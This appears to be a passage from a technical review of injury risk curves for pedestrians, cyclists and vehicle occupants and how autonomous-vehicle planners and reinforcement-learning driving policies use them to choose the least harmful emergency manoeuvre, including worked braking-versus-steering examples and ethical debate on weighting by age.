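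The journal version prints the same formula and averages as the preprint. Entering the two heights gives 10.1% and 51.8% for the car, and 10.6% and 90.9% for the pickup, so the formula reproduces all four figures to within a percentage point. However, one sentence in the journal version's discussion gives a risk of 62% for an impact at 50 km/h and 37% at 40 km/h, while the formula gives 55% and 33%. A curve that reaches 50% at 49 km/h cannot reach 62% at 1 km/h faster, so engineers should use the formula.

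The pickup result is less certain than the effect of speed, because the sample included only 18 pickups and the evidence that height steepens the curve is barely statistically significant (p = 0.047). Below about 23 km/h, the formula's last term also makes a taller vehicle look safer. At 15 km/h, the formula gives a risk of 5.6% for the car and 3.3% for the pickup. Monfort and Mueller conclude only that height matters less in slow impacts, so this reversal is probably an artefact of the formula and a planner shouldn't act on it.

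### Older vehicles and German vehicles

Tefft's 2013 journal article, which has the same title as the 2011 report, gives final curves for death and for injuries of AIS 4 or more. It has no MAIS 3+ curve, so only the figures for death can be compared directly with those from IIHS:

| Risk of death | Tefft (crashes from 1994–1998) | Monfort and Mueller (2015–2022) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38.8 km/h | 50.3 km/h |
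| 25% | 52.3 km/h | 59.2 km/h |
| 50% | 65.3 km/h | 68.0 km/h |
| 75% | 77.2 km/h | 77.1 km/h |
| 90% | 87.9 km/h | 85.9 km/h |

The curves nearly agree at high speeds but differ at low ones. At 38.8 km/h, where Tefft's curve gives a 10% risk of death, the IIHS formula gives about 2%. Monfort and Mueller had expected the newer curve to show a higher risk, because American vehicles have grown. They suggest that Tefft's sample was unusual because it had more pickups (13% against 8%) and some cargo vans. Better medical care since the 1990s may also have lowered the risk of death.

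A gap this large can affect a planner's choice. In the earlier example, braking carried an 80% chance of a 20 mph impact and swerving a 15% chance of a 35 mph impact. Under the IIHS risks of death, braking was clearly better, with 0.008 expected deaths against 0.029. Interpolating between Tefft's points gives risks of about 6% at 20 mph and 32% at 35 mph, which makes the two actions practically equal, at 0.049 and 0.048 expected deaths.

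Germany has a larger and more continuous record of reconstructed crashes, the German In-Depth Accident Study. Lübbe, Wu and Jeppsson (2022) used these data in *Safe speeds* to estimate that a pedestrian's risk of serious injury reaches 10% at 29 km/h, compared with 24 km/h in the IIHS study. Monfort and Mueller describe their curves as shifted 20–40% towards lower speeds across the whole range.

Vehicle shape probably explains most of the shift. Cars made up 87% of the German sample, and Monfort and Mueller's separate curve for a US car of median height came close to the German one. Tefft's 2011 report found a similar pattern in an older comparison. The risk of death reached 10% at 23 mph in the US and at 33 mph in a German study of people hit by cars. When Tefft considered only 45-year-olds hit by cars, as in the German estimate, the US figure rose to 30 mph, so the mix of ages and vehicles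 accounted for 7 mph of the 10 mph difference.

So an agent should choose a curve that suits the shape of its own vehicle, or one that includes front-end height, before considering which country the data came from. Waymo operates in the US but has used German data for pedestrians. Its study *TARGET setting for high severity collisions*, by Campolettano, Scanlon and colleagues, puts the 10% point for pedestrians at 34 km/h. For an average US pedestrian and vehicle, the IIHS formula gives 22% at that speed. Lübbe and colleagues' lower figure of 29 km/h also comes from German crashes, so the fleet cannot be the only reason for the difference.

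### People inside the vehicle

For occupants, Wang's NHTSA curves use the same S-shaped function but take delta-v, written *D* and measured in miles per hour. The percentages below follow from the formulas:

| Crash type | *z* for MAIS 3+ | Risk at 25 km/h | Risk at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| All crashes | −6.9540 + 0.1637*D* | 1.2% | 13.4% |
| Frontal | −6.9774 + 0.1620*D* | 1.1% | 12.5% |
| Rear-end | −8.0329 + 0.1793*D* | 0.5% | 7.9% |

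Doubling the delta-v from 25 to 50 km/h multiplies the risk by more than ten in every row. For a car travelling at 15 m/s, hitting the rigid pole produces twice the delta-v of hitting the empty parked car, but the frontal curve gives each occupant an 18% risk of serious injury against the pole and 1.4% against the parked car. If the car hit an average pedestrian at that speed, the IIHS formula would give the pedestrian a 64% risk. A planner with these three numbers would choose the parked car.

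The pole figure is the weakest of the three. The Road Safety Foundation found too little evidence to set a safe speed for cars that run off the road, because the outcome depends on the object, its distance from the lane and the angle of impact.

The NHTSA data also cover only crashes that left at least one passenger vehicle needing a tow, so the curves may overstate the risk in milder crashes. Wang could use only about a third of the occupants in the database and did not adjust for the rest, who lacked an injury score, a delta-v or both. About two-thirds of the occupants in the rear-end crash group are also in the frontal group, because a car that runs into the back of another has a frontal crash.

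At high speeds the curves contradict each other. Every injury of MAIS 2 or more is also an injury of MAIS 1 or more, so MAIS 2+ can't be more likely than MAIS 1+. Yet the formulas give MAIS 2+ the higher probability above about 56 mph for all crashes and above about 54 mph (87 km/h) for rear-end crashes. Wieberneit and colleagues therefore use the rear-end MAIS 1+ curve only up to 85 km/h.

NHTSA's report has no separate curve for side impacts. *An omni-directional model of injury risk in planar crashes*, by McMurry, Cormier and colleagues, covers them with a single model for every horizontal direction of impact. Waymo includes the paper in its published safety research. The model uses delta-v, the direction of the force, and details of the occupant and vehicle to estimate the risk of MAIS 3+ and MAIS 5+ injuries. It is based on US crashes from 2001 to 2015 and 2017 to 2019, covers adults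 in passenger vehicles, and excludes rollovers.

The risk depends heavily on the direction of impact. Campolettano and colleagues found that it reaches 10% at a closing speed of 99 km/h in frontal crashes, 126 km/h in rear-end crashes and 73 km/h in impacts on the side where the occupant sits. If two equally heavy cars collide at a closing speed of 73 km/h, each has a delta-v of about 36.5 km/h. NHTSA's all-crash curve gives a risk of 4% at that delta-v, less than half the 10% for a side impact, because about 70% of the occupants in its data were in frontal crashes.

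A model that uses the direction of the force also depends on the agent predicting that direction correctly. Galloway (2023), in *Assessing Effects of Object Detection Performance on Simulated Crash Outcomes*, measured the errors of a real perception system on a test road and then simulated 2,100 evasive paths, half with those errors and half with perfect perception. The errors barely affected impact speed, but they sometimes changed the injury risk calculated with McMurry and colleagues' model, mainly by changing the direction of the force.

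### Lorries and buses

Injury risk curves for pedestrians hit by cars do not apply to heavy vehicles. In another Waymo study, *Passenger and heavy vehicle collisions with pedestrians*, Schubert, Babisch and colleagues fitted separate curves for the two vehicle types, using data from German crashes between 1999 and 2021. At low speeds, lorries and buses were more likely than passenger vehicles to cause serious injuries.

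Part of the reason is what happens after the first contact. The underside of the vehicle caused the pedestrian's worst injury in 20% of collisions with heavy vehicles and 6% of those with passenger vehicles. The initial impact caused it in 23% of heavy-vehicle collisions and 36% of passenger-vehicle collisions. A low impact speed therefore does not guarantee a low risk with a lorry, and the planner also needs to predict whether the lorry will stop before it runs over the person. The heavy-vehicle curves are based on only 87 frontal collisions, compared with 2,524 for passenger vehicles, so their exact values are much less certain.

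### Children, cyclists and falls

The IIHS sample excludes anyone under 16, because a bonnet of a given height hits a child higher on the body than an adult. It also excludes pedestrians struck by any part of a vehicle other than the front, and impacts below 5 km/h. The formula still returns a number for all of these excluded cases.

The formula probably underestimates the risk to children. It assumes that risk rises steadily with age, so at 30 km/h it gives a nine-year-old girl a 7% risk of serious injury and a 30-year-old woman 13%. Schubert and colleagues included children in their data and found that they had a higher risk than young adults. Their model uses the pedestrian's height relative to the bumper as well as age, which makes it a much better starting point for a car near a school, although it is based on German vehicles.

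Lübbe and colleagues' curves reach a 10% risk of serious injury at closing speeds of 44 km/h for cyclists and 48 km/h for motorcyclists hit by the front of a car. Campolettano and colleagues put both at 49 km/h. This close agreement is reassuring, but both studies again rely on German crashes. In cross-validation, the average area under the curve for Lübbe and colleagues' models ranged from 0.66 to 0.94, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. This measures how well a model separates people with an injury of a given severity from those without one, but does not measure calibration.

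Another Waymo model covers motorcyclists struck by other parts of a car. In *A mechanistic approach to modeling omnidirectional motorcyclist injury risk*, Schubert, Campolettano and colleagues fitted it to 2,499 collisions, 41% of which involved the side or rear of the car.

Falls are harder to handle. The Road Safety Foundation notes that a person can break a bone just by losing their balance, so even a gentle push carries some risk. Pedestrian injury curves include injuries from hitting the ground, but only after a collision with a vehicle far heavier than the person. If a 50 kg robot hits a 75 kg person and the two then move together, the person's speed changes by 40% of the impact speed, compared with 95% for a typical car. Using the robot's speed in a curve made for cars would therefore misjudge the blow, and it still wouldn't predict whether the person would fall or how they would land.

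For industrial robots that share a workspace with people, the international specification ISO/TS 15066 limits the force and pressure of contact for each part of the body, based largely on when contact starts to hurt. A robot can use these limits to rule out a movement but not to calculate expected harm, because they don't give the probability of injury when a contact exceeds them.

### What to do outside the data

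A planner should store the range of the underlying data with each formula and check that a predicted collision falls within it before using the result. The IIHS curve covers frontal impacts at 5 km/h or more on people aged 16 to 92. Half of the impact speeds were between 19 and 61 km/h, so estimates for much higher speeds deserve less trust, even though the formula allows them.

If a case falls outside the range, the planner should switch to a curve that covers it, such as Schubert and colleagues' model for a child. If no curve covers it, the planner can use the risk in the nearest known case as a lower limit. For example, a car with only the IIHS curve could assume that a child's risk is at least as high as a young adult's.

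Raising the injury estimate for one person makes the agent more likely to hit someone else. If, to be cautious, it doubles its estimate of a child's risk but leaves an adult's unchanged, it will swerve towards the adult more often. Designers may want to protect children this way, but they should set that ethical weighting openly instead of hiding it in the injury estimate.

A better way to handle uncertainty is to compare the actions using both low and high plausible risks for everyone involved. If the same action is best each time, the choice does not depend on which curve is right. In the example of braking or swerving, braking leads to far fewer expected deaths under the IIHS figures and almost the same number under Tefft's, so an agent that minimises deaths should brake. When the curves disagree more sharply, slowing down is usually the safer default, because every curve gives the same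 person a lower risk in a slower impact of the same kind.

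## Choosing the action with the least expected harm

An injury risk curve gives one number for one person in one collision. To choose an evasive action, a planner has to collect such numbers for everyone nearby, under every movement the car can still make. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Generate a set of movements that the car can physically carry out from its present position and speed.
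2. For each movement, predict where the other road users will be and calculate the probability of hitting each of them.
3. For each possible collision, work out the impact speed or delta-v and read the injury risk off a suitable curve.
4. Combine the results into one cost per movement and pick the movement with the lowest cost.
5. Carry out the first fraction of a second of that movement, take new measurements and start again.

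Tyre grip limits the car's first action because braking and turning draw on the same fixed amount. A car that turns as hard as it can has almost no grip left for braking. Replanning can correct for a poor prediction only while the car still has alternatives. If the car swerves at full speed for half a second, it can no longer use the distance it covered in that time to brake.

### Braking or steering: a worked example

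A car is travelling at 50 km/h when a pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead. The car covers 4.2 metres during a 0.3-second delay before it brakes. Braking at 7 m/s² over the remaining 10.8 metres slows it to 23 km/h at contact. The formula from Monfort and Mueller gives a 9.6% risk of a MAIS 3+ injury for an adult of average age hit by a car of median front-end height. The collision changes the car's speed by only about 1 km/h, so its occupants are practically safe.

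The alternative is to steer round the pedestrian into an empty parked car. Steering leaves the tyres little grip for braking, so the car hits the parked car at close to 50 km/h. If the two cars have the same mass, the delta-v is 25 km/h, and Wang's frontal curve gives each occupant a 1.1% risk. If the swerve were certain to clear the pedestrian, a driver alone in the car would face about an eighth of the risk that braking imposes on the pedestrian.

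The swerve is far from certain to miss the pedestrian. At 50 km/h the car covers the 10.8 metres in 0.78 seconds. An immediate sideways acceleration of 7 m/s² would move it 2.1 metres to the side in that time, but if the steering takes another 0.2 seconds to take effect, it moves only 1.2 metres. A car 1.8 metres wide has to move about 1.15 metres to clear a half-metre-wide person in the middle of its path, so the delay leaves only a few centimetres to spare. In the same 0.78 seconds, a pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s covers 1.1 metres, perhaps in the direction of the swerve. If the car hits them, it is still travelling at about 50 km/h, and their risk rises to 41%.

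Let *q* be the probability that the swerve fails to clear the pedestrian, and suppose the car hits the parked car either way. With one person on board, the expected number of serious injuries is

braking: 0.096

steering: 0.41*q* + 0.011

| Chance that the swerve hits the pedestrian | Steering | Braking | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.032 | 0.096 | Steer |
| 10% | 0.053 | 0.096 | Steer |
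| 20% | 0.094 | 0.096 | About equal |
| 30% | 0.135 | 0.096 | Brake |
| 50% | 0.218 | 0.096 | Brake |

Steering has the lower expected harm only if *q* is below about 20%. With only a few centimetres to spare, a car could not count on *q* being that low, so it should brake. If the pedestrian were half a metre further to the side, away from the swerve, the car would have room for error and steering would probably be the better choice.

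The 20% threshold depends on several details. Each extra passenger adds 0.011 to the expected harm from steering, so with four people on board the threshold falls to 12%. Braking also delays the car's arrival by 0.3 seconds. If one pedestrian in five used that time to get clear, the threshold would be 16%. The collision also pushes the parked car away at 25 km/h, so anyone standing behind it would face roughly the same risk that the swerve was meant to remove.

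The decision depends most on which injury the planner minimises. Monfort and Mueller's formula gives the pedestrian a 0.2% risk of death in the braked impact and 5.3% in the one at 50 km/h, and Wang's formula gives an occupant a 0.14% risk. A planner that minimises deaths should therefore steer only if the chance of hitting the pedestrian is below about 1%.

### A planner with several principles

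The calculation above adds up the injuries and takes the smaller total. The planner of Geisslinger and colleagues, a starting point for later work on how cars should share out risk, also considers who bears the harm. Its harm function is

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

where c₀ and c₁ are fitted coefficients, with one set for people inside vehicles and another for pedestrians and cyclists, and c_area depends on which part of the vehicle takes the impact. The US crash records behind the fit contain a bias against front-seat passengers, which the researchers reduced by treating the left and right sides of a vehicle alike.

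Multiplying H by the probability of collision gives each road user's risk *R* on a given path. The planner then combines four principles into one cost:

J = w_B(J_B − J_R) + w_E J_E + w_M J_M

- J_B, the Bayes principle, is the average risk over all road users. Minimising it minimises the total.
- J_E, the equality principle, is the average difference in risk between pairs of road users.
- J_M, the maximin principle, is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer on the path, however unlikely, raised to a power γ of at least 1. It follows the philosopher John Rawls in giving priority to the worst-off. The power shrinks the term, which would otherwise give remote possibilities too much weight.
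- J_R, the responsibility principle, subtracts part of the risk of people who helped to create the danger. It multiplies each person's risk by a share *r* between 0 and just under 1.

To set *r*, the planner maps the area each road user could reach while obeying the traffic rules. If a collision would happen outside that area, that road user bears some responsibility for it. Drivers always bear a small share, which depends on their vehicle's mass, because motor vehicles create most of the danger in traffic.

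The printed formula for responsibility is flawed because J_B divides each person's risk by the number of road users, but J_R does not. With two road users and an *r* above one half, the planner would lower its cost function by putting the responsible person in more danger, which Geisslinger and colleagues explicitly set out to prevent. Dividing J_R by the same number solves the problem.

In the braking example, leaving out responsibility and taking a 10% chance that the swerve fails, the other three terms come out as follows:

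| Term | Braking | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes | 0.048 | 0.026 |
| Equality | 0.096 | 0.030 |
| Maximin (γ = 1) | 0.096 | 0.413 |

Total risk and equality both favour steering, but maximin favours braking because a failed swerve would hit the pedestrian at full speed. If all three terms have equal weight, the planner brakes when γ is 1 or 2 and steers when it is 3, so the choice depends on a parameter with no obvious moral meaning.

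Tolksdorf and colleagues report a related criticism from 2023, in which the philosophers Lukas Kirchmair and Norbert Paulo objected that the planner takes some principles out of context and that the principles may directly oppose each other. The example supports the second objection. Geisslinger and colleagues accept that someone has to choose the weights, and they want this done by social consensus, which may differ between countries.

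### The maximum acceptable risk

Before ranking the possible paths, the planner rules out any that exceed its maximum acceptable risk, unless they all do. In an example from Geisslinger and colleagues, a car stays behind a cyclist, however much time it loses, because overtaking would exceed that maximum and staying behind would not.

The limit on risk cannot be zero, because then the car would never move. Speed limits and rules on following distance imply some accepted level of risk, but no law states it as a number, and Geisslinger and colleagues do not set one.

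This limit can do little once the pedestrian has stepped out, because braking and steering would both exceed any plausible value. Before then, a low enough limit would rule out driving past a line of stopped cars at 50 km/h if the planner assigned some probability to a person appearing between them.

### What the 2,000 scenarios showed

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of recorded and hand-made traffic situations. They compared it with a selfish version, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard version, which ignored risk. They gave equal weight to all the principles they tested. The researchers left out responsibility because the other road users followed fixed paths and did not react to the car.

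Most risks were close to zero, so the comparison used the 100 highest in each group of road users. Both planners that considered risk lowered it for everyone. Compared with the selfish planner, the ethical planner left the car at similar risk and put others at much less, especially pedestrians and cyclists, who still faced more risk than anyone else.

In the simulated collisions, however, the total harm to people outside the car was about the same with the ethical planner as with the selfish one. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to the small number of accidents and to inaccuracies in the risk model. The test therefore shows that the planner can shift its own risk estimates in the intended direction, but gives little evidence that fewer people outside the car would get hurt.

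### Counting risk from the other side

Geisslinger and colleagues' planner estimates everyone's risk from what the car itself can detect. Tolksdorf and colleagues argued in February 2026 that this misses part of the danger. Suppose an automated car overtakes a slower vehicle through that vehicle's blind spot and then cuts in. The automated car has tracked the other vehicle throughout and calculates a low risk, but the other driver has not seen it coming and may move the wrong way.

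Their planner therefore calculates two risks for each pair of road users. One uses the car's uncertainty about the other road user, and the other uses an estimate of that road user's uncertainty about the car. The planner averages each kind over all nearby road users and sums it over the next two seconds, which gives an egoistic cost J_e and an altruistic cost J_a. The collective cost is their mean:

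J_c = (J_e + J_a) / 2

If harm is measured by injuries in the braking example, an egoistic planner always brakes, because hitting a parked car endangers the people in the car and hitting a pedestrian does not. An altruistic planner steers if the chance of hitting the pedestrian is below 23%. For a collective planner, the threshold is the 20% calculated earlier. These two thresholds are close because a modern car protects its occupants well at this speed.

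In simulation, the collective planner struck the best balance of the three. It raised the car's own risk slightly, as reported earlier, but lowered everyone else's by more. The altruistic planner did worst overall because it put the car in much more danger without consistently making others safer than the collective planner did. Of the 683 scenarios, 547 were turns at T-junctions, 71 were merges and 65 came from recordings of a US highway.

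The estimate of what others expect also changed how the car drove. In one merge, the car accelerated into a narrow gap between the first two vehicles when the other drivers could predict its movements well. When they could not, it slowed down and merged into the larger gap behind the second vehicle.

These results are based on the energy-based severity score described earlier, not on injury. Tolksdorf and colleagues expect a better severity model to widen the difference between the two sides of a collision. An obvious next step, most important for cyclists and pedestrians, is to combine their two perspectives with separate injury curves for each person.

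### Steering past a blocked junction

The choice in the braking example depended on how often a swerve succeeds. Arab and colleagues estimated this in an April 2026 study of a different emergency, in which a lorry blocks a T-junction. The main comparison uses 1,165 of the study's 1,880 simulations, all on a dry road at 30 to 72 km/h, with 0.25 to 2.95 seconds left before the collision. The rest repeat the test on a coarser grid or vary the grip.

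In these dry-road runs, steering avoided 81% of collisions and emergency braking avoided 45%. Braking avoided none above about 56 km/h, while steering still avoided about 35% at 72 km/h. The mean residual impact speed was 9.0 km/h with the best strategy, a controlled drift, and 18.9 km/h with braking. On ice, with one second left, no strategy worked at any speed.

The study measures speed and uses no injury curve. Its closest substitute is a seven-level scale of losses, from customer dissatisfaction to death, and an average over that scale is a poor measure of how badly people are hurt.

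Steering's lower mean impact speed may not mean fewer serious injuries, because the paper leaves unclear whether an avoided collision counts as an impact at 0 km/h. If it does, the remaining collisions average 47 km/h after steering (9.0 ÷ 0.19) and 34 km/h after braking (18.9 ÷ 0.55). Treating the lorry as immovable and entering these averages into Wang's frontal curve gives an occupant a 1.9% risk of serious injury per emergency with steering and 1.6% with braking. If the means cover only actual collisions, the risk is much lower with steering, at 0.04% against 0.3% with braking.

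Arab and colleagues describe the usual alternative to full avoidance at this junction as an "unavoidable high-energy collision". That description fits the first reading better. The estimates are rough because they replace a range of speeds with one average, but they show that halving the mean impact speed might not reduce serious injuries.

### Whether a car should weigh injuries at all

Some people think a car in an emergency should follow the traffic rules and brake in its lane, whatever the expected injuries. *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making* (Pickering and Burnham, 2022) calls staying on course the deontological approach. Deontological theories of ethics judge an act by whether it respects a duty, even when breaking the duty would have better results.

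The duty in question forbids redirecting a danger onto someone it did not threaten. A pedestrian who steps in front of a car is in danger because of where they both are, whereas a bystander hit by a swerving car is hurt because a designer decided in advance to accept that injury for another person's safety. On this view, nobody gave the designer the authority to make that decision, even if it reduces total injury. Other road users can also predict braking in the lane, and a court can check afterwards whether the car did it. Some engineers have a similar aim. Geisslinger and colleagues cite a 2017 safety model by Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua that is meant to guarantee that a car is never responsible for an accident.

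Pickering and Burnham take the opposite side. In their main scenario, a car with two occupants must hit either a rigid barrier or two pedestrians. The car brakes hard either way and steers towards the lower predicted injury, counting every person equally. They expect that people would almost always prefer this approach if severity could be predicted. They cite a survey by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan in which 75% of participants chose the path with the fewest deaths. However, those participants chose between outcomes that were known for certain, and majority support does not refute the objection that the majority has no right to make this trade.

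A better reply is that every planner distributes risk, at least implicitly, as Geisslinger and colleagues point out. A car that always brakes in its lane, as the egoistic planner would in the example, gives the pedestrian a 9.6% risk of serious injury and its own occupants almost none. Ordinary driving also distributes risk, since a car that leaves a cyclist more room while overtaking moves closer to the oncoming traffic. These risks exist whether or not anyone calculates them, but they are harder to see without the calculation.

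This reply refutes the claim that a fixed rule is neutral, but redirecting a danger may still be morally different from leaving it where it was, and a person on the pavement could reasonably object to a swerve on that ground. The objection is weak in the worked example because the swerve adds risk mainly for the people who chose to travel in the car. It would be much stronger if the car could avoid the pedestrian only by driving into a bus queue.

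A single planner can combine the two views. Pickering and Burnham describe earlier work on ordinary driving by Thornton, Pan and Gerdes, in which the controller treats some duties as fixed constraints and minimises a cost function within them. For emergencies, a designer could similarly forbid any path onto a pavement and have the planner compare expected harm among the remaining paths. Braking in the lane is also a sensible default when the car cannot estimate how likely a swerve is to succeed, whatever one's view of the ethics.

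### Leaving out age and sex

Even people who accept weighing injuries usually want to limit what goes into the estimate. A commission appointed by Germany's transport ministry set such limits in BMVI's *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017). When an accident is unavoidable, the commission forbids any distinction between individuals by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution, according to a summary by iMOVE Australia, a transport research centre. Christoph Lütge, a member of the commission, explains in TUM's *World’s first ethical guidelines for automated driving* that human dignity is inviolable, so a car that must hit either a child or an older person may not choose between them by age.

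In *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020), the European Commission's expert group asked for pedestrians and cyclists to have similar protection to other road users. Geisslinger and colleagues cite this demand in support of their planner.

Leaving out a pedestrian's sex reduces accuracy only slightly. In Monfort and Mueller's data, men's odds of a serious injury were 0.89 times women's, with a confidence interval from 0.34 to 2.28, so the study found no clear difference. Leaving out age causes larger errors. In the braking example, the risk at 23 km/h is 6% for a 25-year-old and 21% for a 75-year-old, but a planner that assumes an average age uses 9.6% for both.

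Ignoring age can lead to a worse choice even when only one pedestrian is involved. Suppose the pedestrian is 75 and the swerve has a 25% chance of hitting them. A planner that ignores age estimates the risk of serious injury as 0.096 for braking and 0.115 for steering, so it brakes. With age included, the risks are 0.214 for braking and 0.172 for steering, so it should have steered. Braking causes about four extra serious injuries in every 100 such emergencies. Using age here would not favour one pedestrian over another, so it is debatable whether a ban on distinguishing between individuals should cover it.

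When a car must hit one of two pedestrians, accounting for age can change which one it hits. Suppose braking means hitting a 75-year-old at 23 km/h and steering means hitting a 25-year-old at 30 km/h. If the estimate ignores age, the risks appear to be 9.6% and 14.7%, so the car would brake. If it includes age, they are 21% and 9%, so the car would steer into the younger person. Lütge rules out this kind of choice. He objects to choosing by age however accurate the estimate is, so better injury data would not change his answer.

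Designers who leave age out can still keep the estimates calibrated across the population by using a risk curve averaged over the ages of the people the car is likely to meet. Entering the average age into the formula instead can underestimate the risk. If half of the pedestrians were 25 and half were 75, their average risk in the braked impact would be 13.7%, but the formula gives 11.6% for a 50-year-old.

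## Training a driving policy to reduce injury

The planners described so far use a formula to calculate the expected harm of each path while the car is driving. A trained policy has no such formula. It learns about harm only through the rewards and penalties it receives in simulation, so its designers have to build severity into those numbers. Training adjusts the policy to maximise the expected value of

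Σₜ γᵗ rₜ

where rₜ is the reward at step *t*, and γ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In ordinary driving, most of the reward comes from making progress along the route, and a collision adds a penalty. How the penalty varies between collisions determines which crashes the policy learns to avoid most.

### From a flat penalty to an injury curve

The simplest design gives every collision the same penalty. Recent systems still do this, including the one in *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026). *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) subtracts 5 points for any collision, and the same amount for leaving the drivable area by more than half a metre.

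Other designers make the penalty depend on speed. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, use −*C*(1 + 0.1*v*), where *v* is the car's speed in metres per second and *C* is a weight. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) has a nearly identical term. A third option is to set the penalty to the probability of injury given by an injury risk curve.

Suppose two policies respond differently to the same emergency. Policy A brakes and hits a pedestrian at 20 km/h in 20% of cases. Policy B swerves and hits the pedestrian at 50 km/h in 10% of cases. The table gives the average penalty for each, using Monfort and Mueller's formula for the injury curve:

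| Penalty for a collision | Policy A | Policy B | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat (1 point) | 0.20 | 0.10 | B |
| 1 + 0.1*v* | 0.31 | 0.24 | B |
| *v*² | 6.2 | 19.3 | A |
| Probability of MAIS 3+ injury | 0.015 | 0.055 | A |

The flat penalty favours B because it crashes half as often, although it would seriously injure almost four times as many people. The linear speed penalty also favours B, because the penalty is only about 50% higher at 50 km/h than at 20 km/h. The risk of serious injury is more than seven times as high, so a speed-based penalty has to rise steeply enough to reflect that difference in harm.

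The penalty also has to use the right speed. If *v* is the car's own speed, a car that stops in front of a fast lorry receives the smallest possible penalty, however hard the lorry hits it.

A different problem with an injury curve is its scale. Sisask and colleagues' policy earns 0.25 points for each waypoint it reaches. If they replaced their penalty with an unscaled injury curve, the penalty for hitting a pedestrian at 20 km/h would be only 0.07 points, so the policy could gain points by hitting a pedestrian to reach a waypoint. Multiplying the curve by a large constant fixes this without changing how the penalties for different crashes compare. But the constant also sets how much progress the policy will give up to avoid an injury, and if it is too large, the car may hardly move.

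*DriveVLM-RL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested a policy whose only reward was −1 for a collision. The policy averaged 0.45 km/h on new routes in CARLA, a driving simulator, and completed none of them.

Their own method shows that a policy can crash more gently even with a flat collision penalty. During training, a vision-language model describes dangers in the camera images, and the reward favours a lower speed when the scene looks riskier. The resulting policy had 0.20 collisions per test episode, at an average impact speed of 1.75 km/h. An earlier method by some of the same researchers had 0.10 collisions per episode, at 10.09 km/h. Counting only collisions would make the earlier method look twice as good, although its crashes were almost six times as fast. The results varied widely across the three training runs, so neither difference is certain.

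### Counting people or measuring injury

The clearest test of an injury-based reward is still the 2019 study by Porav and Newman, because it trained two policies that differed only in their reward. The first reward subtracts one point for every pedestrian or car occupant involved in a collision. The second is

R₂ = −[ *n*_ped / (1 + e^(6.9 − 0.09*v*)) + *n*_occ (0.621Δv / 71)⁴ ]

where *n*_ped and *n*_occ are the numbers of pedestrians and occupants involved, and both speeds are in km/h. The paper describes its results as risks of severe injury, but both curves estimate the risk of death.

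The second reward subtracts 0.083 if the car hits a pedestrian at 50 km/h, and 0.0023 per occupant if it hits a parked car with a delta-v of 25 km/h. With one person on board, the penalty for hitting the pedestrian is therefore 36 times as large. The first reward penalizes both collisions equally.

The policies learned in CARLA in three stages:

1. A network called a variational autoencoder learned to compress each image into 128 numbers. The images were only 64 by 64 pixels, and each pixel carried a label such as "pedestrian", "vehicle" or "pole" instead of a colour.
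2. A recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier images, learned to predict the next set of 128 numbers from the current set and the car's action.
3. The policy received the current and predicted sets and learned by trial and error how to steer, accelerate and brake.

Scenarios began with the car travelling at 1 to 30 m/s, with up to ten other cars and ten other pedestrians nearby. The baseline braked in a straight line. At 20 m/s (45 mph), the estimated risks were:

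| Time to collision | Person at risk | Braking only | Counting reward | Injury reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | Pedestrian | 5.40% | 2.46% | 1.09% |
| 0.5 s | Occupant | 0.372% | 0.467% | 0.001% |
| 0.75 s | Pedestrian | 0.36% | 0.19% | 0.17% |
| 0.75 s | Occupant | 0.60% | 0.75% | 0.12% |
| 1.0 s | Pedestrian | 0.06% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 s | Occupant | 0.04% | 0.05% | 0.02% |

Most of the benefit for pedestrians came from steering, since both policies did much better than braking alone. The choice of reward mattered more for occupants. At this speed, the policy trained on a count of people put occupants at higher risk than braking alone, while the policy trained on injury lowered their risk.

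At 30 m/s with half a second left, the counting policy had a lower risk than the injury-trained policy for both pedestrians (2.86% against 3.49%) and occupants (0.58% against 0.66%). In every other combination in the paper's tables, the injury-trained policy did at least as well. The tables give no error margins, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

The comparison also favours the injury reward because Porav and Newman scored all the policies with the same curves they used to train one of them. A fairer test would use a different curve, such as one for serious injury. The other road users could not react, and the policy received perfectly labelled images, which a real camera system would not provide. On an ordinary processor, the policy took about 100 milliseconds to choose an action, two-fifths of the 250 milliseconds available in the hardest cases. A graphics card cut this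 to 30 milliseconds.

### Braking with a vehicle close behind

*How to Brake?*, published by Wang and colleagues in December 2025, removes steering from the problem. Three vehicles drive in a line and exchange data by radio. The leading vehicle brakes as hard as it can, and the last one does the same 0.8 seconds later. The policy controls the middle vehicle, which can respond after 0.5 seconds.

Full braking is a poor choice here because the middle vehicle reacts sooner and has better brakes than the one behind. In the tests, full braking caused more harm on average when the vehicles started farther apart, because the speed difference between the middle and last vehicles had more time to grow before they collided.

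The harm to vehicle *i* in a collision with vehicle *j* is

Hᵢ = *m*ⱼ / (*m*ᵢ + *m*ⱼ) × (closing speed)²

This assigns more harm to the lighter vehicle. But the policy minimises the total harm, and the two mass fractions add up to one, so the total for each collision is the squared closing speed. Hitting a motorcycle would therefore count as no worse than hitting a lorry at the same closing speed. This hardly affected the tests, where the vehicles weighed 4.5, 5.5 and 5.9 tonnes.

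A harm term based on squared speed also understates the harm in the worst crashes. When delta-v doubles from 25 to 50 km/h, the term quadruples, but the risk of serious injury on NHTSA's rear-end curve rises to about 16 times its earlier value.

The full reward also includes penalties for short gaps and jerky braking, and a bonus for finishing without a collision. Wang and colleagues trained policies with two standard algorithms, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and soft actor-critic (SAC). They then combined each policy with an existing formula that finds the least harmful constant deceleration. In an emergency, the hybrid system simulates what the policy would do, compares the predicted harm with that of the formula's deceleration, and uses the option with the lower predicted harm.

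They tested the hybrids in 10,000 random scenarios with gaps of 5 to 10 metres and speeds of 18 to 22 m/s:

| Strategy for the middle vehicle | Scenarios with a collision | Average harm |
|---|---|---|
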